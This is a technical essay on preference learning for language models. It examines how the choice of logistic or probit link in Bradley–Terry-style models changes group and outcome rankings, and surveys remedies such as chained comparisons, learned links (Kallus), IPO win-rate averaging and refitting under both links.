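Another problem is that reward models for small groups are poorly estimated. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers short ones. Max-min training served the minority badly unless the minority supplied about 20% of the data. They instead learn features common to all groups from the whole data set and estimate only the weights on those features separately for each group. This raised win rates by up to 20% over max-min training.

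Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose rewards imply the most spread-out distribution over answers. Noisy choices shrink a group's fitted score differences, which tends to spread out that distribution. A group of careless annotators could therefore look worse off than a group with clear but unmet preferences.

The minimum rule also has practical drawbacks. *APPA* (2026) points out that it discards every reward except the worst group's at each step, and that learning may stall once that group improves. *APPA* instead weights every group based on its past rewards, using a log-sum-exp rule while the groups are far apart and a plain average once they are close. Log-sum-exp is the form of the Kolm–Pollak rule, so if the rewards are preference scores, the rule's degree of inequality aversion depends on the unit of those scores.

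*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) compares groups by expected preference probabilities instead of average rewards. In the two-group example, these probabilities are 74.5% and 90%, so group 1 is worse off under either link.

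## Ways to make a ranking depend less on the link

Comparing groups by preference probability removes the link from the comparison, but it also discards the score differences that sums and concave transforms rely on. An analyst who wants to keep those differences can measure large gaps in small steps, estimate the link from the data, or report how much the ranking depends on it. Each approach has a drawback and can fail.

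### Measuring large gaps in small steps

The logistic and probit links nearly agree about mild preferences. For preference probabilities between 25% and 75%, the ratio of logit to probit score varies by only about 2%, from 1.60 to 1.63. So instead of asking people to compare A with B directly, an experimenter can ask them to compare A with a slightly worse option, that option with a slightly worse one, and so on down to B. If every step goes in the same direction and stays below 75%, the steps' logit scores add up to 1.60 to 1.63 times the total of their probit scores, however far apart A and B are. A change of link can then reverse a lead in the group's summed scores only if the lead is smaller than about 2%. The limit was 24% when the group included a direct 99% preference.

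In the vote between A and B, Person 1 had a 99% preference for A, the other two people each had a 90% preference for B, and the winner depended on the link. Suppose the experimenter splits Person 1's preference into five equal steps and each of the others' into two.

| True noise | Person 1's steps | The others' steps | Logit total | Probit total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 71.5% | 75.0% | +0.20: A wins | +0.14: A wins |
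| Normal | 67.9% | 73.9% | −0.42: B wins | −0.24: B wins |

Analysts who use different links now all pick the winner that the true link implies. The sizes of the steps that add up to the direct 99% give information about the shape of the link, which the 99% alone does not.

Small steps need more comparisons for the same precision. If the noise is Gumbel, the standard error of Person 1's logit score is 0.32 with 1,000 direct comparisons and 0.35 with the same 1,000 spread over five steps. If the noise is normal, the standard error of the probit score rises from 0.12 to 0.21, so the steps need three times as many comparisons. Even with Gumbel noise and the best allocation of comparisons among the three people, it would take about 41,000 comparisons to put A's lead two standard errors above zero.

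Comparing options only along a long chain also makes the estimated scores less accurate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive error bounds for both links. These bounds depend on the network of compared pairs, mainly through its spectral gap, which is small when only a few connections hold the network together. For 20 options with nearly equal scores, the average squared error is about seven times as large when people compare only neighbours in a chain as when they spread the same number of comparisons over every pair. Extra connections reduce the error, and they need not involve lopsided pairs. If neighbours split 60/40, options two places apart split about 69/31, which is still in the range where the links agree.

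Experimenters seldom know beforehand which options are close, but software can choose pairs during the experiment. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated six ways of choosing pairs among 8, 16 or 32 sounds. Their own method, Sort-MST, keeps a running Elo score for each sound and pairs sounds with similar scores, so that each round's pairs connect all the sounds. It gave the most accurate rankings, and its scores were about as accurate as those of a more demanding Bayesian method. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairing. The simulated listeners had normally distributed noise plus occasional random errors, but the researchers fitted every data set with the logistic link, so pairing similar options worked well even with a mismatched link. They did not test whether a probit fit would have given the same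 scores.

The method fails when the measured steps don't sum to the full difference. Intermediate options often resemble their neighbours, and He and Natenzon's work suggests that people compare similar options more reliably. Suppose the noise is normal, but 15% smaller in Person 1's five steps than in everyone else's comparisons. Person 1's chained score is then too large relative to the others', and the totals become +0.26 in logits and +0.17 in probits. A now wins under both links, although B should. Agreement between links doesn't show that the chained scores are accurate. A few direct comparisons across two or three steps can reveal the problem.

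### Learning the link

An analyst can also estimate the link together with the scores. Kallus developed three ways to do this when training a language model on people's choices, and compared them with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Without using a separate reward model, DPO scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training, and adjusts the language model until the logistic link fits the observed choices as well as possible. Kallus's methods keep this score but don't assume the link is logistic.

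- The first method fits a monotone link. For each candidate language model, it sorts the comparisons by implied score difference and finds the rising curve that best fits the outcomes. It then looks for the model whose best curve gives the highest likelihood.
- The second method plugs in a regression estimate. To predict the outcome at a given score difference, it averages the outcomes of comparisons with similar differences. Small errors in this average have only a second-order effect on the trained model. The method can't tell a set of scores from its mirror image, so the analyst has to check afterwards that higher scores go with winning.
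- The third method ranks pairs of pairs. For each comparison, it takes the winner's implied score minus the loser's, which is negative for an upset. It then asks that the sum of these margins be positive for any two comparisons, so an upset across a small gap is acceptable alongside an expected win across a large one. This relies only on upsets being rarer when the gap is larger.

For the monotone fit, Kallus proves that the trained model approaches the best one as data accumulate, but does not prove how fast. For one class of flexible models, the bounds imply that halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with the regression method and about 4,000 times as much with the ranking method. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual performance may be much better.

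Kallus first tested the methods on synthetic choices among 10 actions, with 1,000 preference pairs per run and 1,000 runs. The link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. At s = 0 the link is an ordinary logistic curve, and an action that scores 1 higher than another is preferred 98% of the time. At s = 1.5 it is preferred only 56% of the time, because the mixed curve is nearly flat in the middle.

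All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s increased, DPO earned less and less reward, and eventually so did the ranking method, because its practical version replaces a yes-or-no criterion with a logistic loss. The monotone fit stayed roughly level but did worse overall. The regression method was best at every value of s.

The second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. For each of 5,000 prompts, Kallus generated two answers, scored them with an existing reward model, and simulated a choice between them with the same family of links. The methods again performed similarly when the link was logistic, and DPO got worse as the link departed from it. This time the ranking method was the most stable of the three, and the other two were noisy. The test had only four replications, each with 25 parameter updates, and Kallus warns that the results "should be read qualitatively".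 To keep training stable, the monotone and regression methods also mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the fitted link, so both still partly assumed a logistic link.

The synthetic links in these tests were much further from logistic than the probit is, so the tests don't show that learning the link would help with the choice between logistic and probit. After the best rescaling, a logistic curve differs from the s = 1.5 link by up to 13 percentage points, but from the probit by less than one. *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) similarly reports that, in repeated decisions, a learner that assumed a logistic link lost less reward than a link-free one when the true link was logistic or close to it. The link-free learner could do better only when the true link was far from logistic. For ordinary preference data, an analyst who merely suspects normal noise may therefore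 lose more precision by estimating the link than by assuming the wrong one.

All three methods assume that every comparison follows the same link. If the noise can vary between comparisons in an unknown way, the choices generally show which answer is better, but no method can recover by how much. If no model in the class being trained can represent the ideal behaviour, each method aims at its own best approximation, and Kallus notes that these three approximations may differ.

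Learning the link also leaves the unit of the scores arbitrary. If an analyst fits a separate curve for each person, each person's scores have their own arbitrary unit, so adding scores across people still requires an assumption about how the units compare.

### Combining probabilities instead of scores

The simplest way to avoid the link is never to convert the probabilities into scores. The *Borda* method ranks each option by its average win rate against a set of opponents. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) applies the same idea to language models. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general training objective,

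E[Ψ(p(y over y′))] − γ · KL(π‖π₀),

where y is an answer from the model being trained, y′ is an answer from a fixed set of opponents, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this gives the same optimum as DPO and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so the reward is the average win rate, and no link appears anywhere.

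Their main reason was overfitting. An 80% preference produces three wins out of three about half the time. Taken at face value, those three wins imply an infinite logit score, and DPO's optimum then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty γ. Under IPO the reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its effect. The IPO loss for a single comparison is

(h − 1/(2γ))²,

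where h is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The loss pulls h towards a fixed target, whereas the logistic loss always rewards a larger gap. With γ = 1, an answer that always beats its only rival becomes e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely relative to that rival as before.

However, a bounded measure is also a choice about how much near-certain preferences should count.

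| Measure | Gain from 50% to 80% | Gain from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Logit score | 1.39 | 2.31 |
| Probit score | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Win probability | 0.30 | 0.009 |

Azar and colleagues object that with logits, a small increase near certainty can count as much as a much larger one near 50%. With win probabilities, the larger increase can count 33 times as much as the smaller. Adding win probabilities is the same as adding scores under a straight-line link, F(d) = ½ + d, for differences between −½ and ½. The method therefore avoids choosing between the logistic and probit links by using a third link.

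Averaging win probabilities can change a ranking on which both links agree. In the earlier example with two people, outcome X beat the baseline with probabilities 0.99 and 0.70, and outcome Y beat it with probability 0.90 for both people. The plain sum put X first under both links, but the average win probability is 84.5% for X and 90% for Y, which puts Y first.

The result also depends on the opponents. Suppose the analyst replaces the baseline with an option that both people prefer to it 95% of the time. If their preferences follow the logistic link, the average win rate falls to 47% for X and 32% for Y. Under the probit link, the figures are 44% and 36%. X now ranks first under both links, although nobody's preferences have changed. Published versions of IPO use different opponents. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the reward as the average win rate against the starting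 model's answers, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) allows any fixed source of answers.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a single set of preference probabilities satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, as it does under any score model, IPO puts the answers in the right order whatever opponents they are compared with. The paper also shows that without strong stochastic transitivity, no fixed sampling rule can guarantee that an answer that beats every other comes first, and for some sets of preferences the choice of opponents can put that answer in any position except last.

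For example, suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If all three are equally common as opponents, and each counts as a draw against itself, B's average win rate is 63% and A's is 53%. A ranks first only if C makes up less than a ninth of the opponents.

Such cases may be uncommon within a single set of judgements. Chen and colleagues built preference tables for groups of four answers from human ratings, and kept 4,924 that were strongly transitive and 118 that contained cycles. But they generated the probabilities by applying the logistic function to differences in ratings, which favours transitivity. Cycles were possible because they varied the attribute rated from pair to pair.

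When a model is trained in repeated rounds, the opponents often come from the model itself, so better answers become more common as opponents. Chen and colleagues show that this can concentrate the model on a single answer when preferences are strongly transitive. Using a fixed set of opponents slows this down, but the ranking then depends on which opponents are in the set.

When the link is wrong, an item's fitted score also depends on which opponents it was compared with. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley–Terry fit then gives the logistic probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Collecting more comparisons of one pair can therefore change the scores of other items, even with unlimited data, whereas under a correct link it only makes the scores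 more precise.

Another idea is to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer, so that the sizes of the differences between items don't have to come from a link. However, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, ranked items by counting wins and proved that with enough data the chance of a wrong ranking falls faster if the analyst discards the strength of each answer and keeps only its direction. In their model, a strong answer is no more likely when two items are far apart than when they are close, so the strengths add only noise. The result may not apply if people give stronger answers for larger differences.

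### Refitting under both links

The fourth approach keeps the scores and checks how much the conclusion depends on them:

1. Fit the scores from the original comparisons under each link, since converting one set of fitted scores isn't enough. If the fit needs regularization, add fractional wins instead of penalizing the scores, so that both links start from the same adjusted data.
2. Match the units if the rule depends on them. Multiplying probit scores by 1.65 is close enough for preferences between 60% and 90%. Plain sums and sums of square roots don't need this step.
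3. Compute the ranking under each link and list every pair of outcomes that changes places.
4. For each reversal, vary one preference probability at a time and find the range in which the links disagree.
5. Report that range beside the estimated probability and its standard error.

The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the vote between A and B, and to X and Y under the sum of square roots. The probabilities are known in both cases, so step 1 only requires looking up the scores.

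| Case | Logistic | Probit | Probability varied | Links disagree between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, plain sum | A by 0.201 | B by 0.237 | Person 1's 99% | 98.8% and 99.5% |
| X or Y, square roots | X by 0.100 | Y by 0.015 | First person's 99% for X | 98.5% and 99.1% |
| X or Y, square roots | X by 0.100 | Y by 0.015 | Second person's 70% for X | 66.2% and 70.7% |

In the second case, a modest error in the mild preference matters as much as one in the extreme preference. If the second person's true probability were 71% instead of 70%, X would rank first under both links. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the 70% estimate is 1.4 percentage points, so the data can't rule out 71%.

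Suppose each person voting between A and B has compared the two options 1,000 times. A leads by 0.6 standard errors in logits, and B leads by 1.7 in probits. Neither link gives a clear winner, so the analyst should report that the data don't settle the matter. With about 12,000 comparisons per person, A would lead by at least two standard errors under the logistic link, and B would do so under the probit link. More comparisons of A with B reduce the sampling error but provide no evidence about the link, so the analyst would do better to collect comparisons involving intermediate options instead.

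A quick supplementary check is to cap every preference at 95% and recompute the ranking. B and Y then come first under both links, so A's and X's leads depended on near-certain preferences. Because the cap is arbitrary, the check identifies the cause of a reversal but not the correct ranking.

Refitting takes little compute for a table of scores but a lot for a large reward model. Two training runs with the same link can also produce different scores, so an analyst would need several runs per link before attributing a reversal to the link.

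The check can miss an error that both links share. In the example by Shapira and colleagues, the preferences form a cycle, so neither link fits them. Comparing fitted with observed probabilities would reveal the poor fit.

### Is the link a convention or a fact?

The remedy that seems natural depends partly on what one thinks a link is. One view is that it is a measurement convention, like the choice between decibels and watts. Fang and colleagues treat it as a replaceable part of a regression model, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry model could be the default for comparisons, much as the normal distribution is for measurements. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a way to match users with language models, uses the probit link because it combines easily with Gaussian processes, a standard tool for estimating unknown functions and their uncertainty. If both links predict the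 observed choices equally well, choosing the more convenient one is unlikely to be a mistake.

The other view is that the link describes how people's choices actually vary, so an analyst can get it wrong. Kallus takes this view and treats the link as an unknown to be learned. The argument is that at most one curve, apart from the choice of unit, can fit a rich enough set of comparisons, so a wrong curve biases the scores and any training that uses them.

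A result by Pukdee and colleagues complicates both views. The logistic link holds exactly when a developer draws every chosen answer from one source, such as a strong model, and every rejected answer independently from another, such as a weak model. Each answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. The link holds because of how the developer built the data set, so it is not evidence about the noise in anyone's judgement.

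The convention view is reasonable when an analyst uses the scores only to predict choices like those in the data. It fails when the analyst chains scores together or extrapolates to near-certain preferences, because the links then make different predictions and at least one must be wrong. Neither view settles whether a 99% preference should outweigh two 90% preferences, which depends on how much each person's interests should count.
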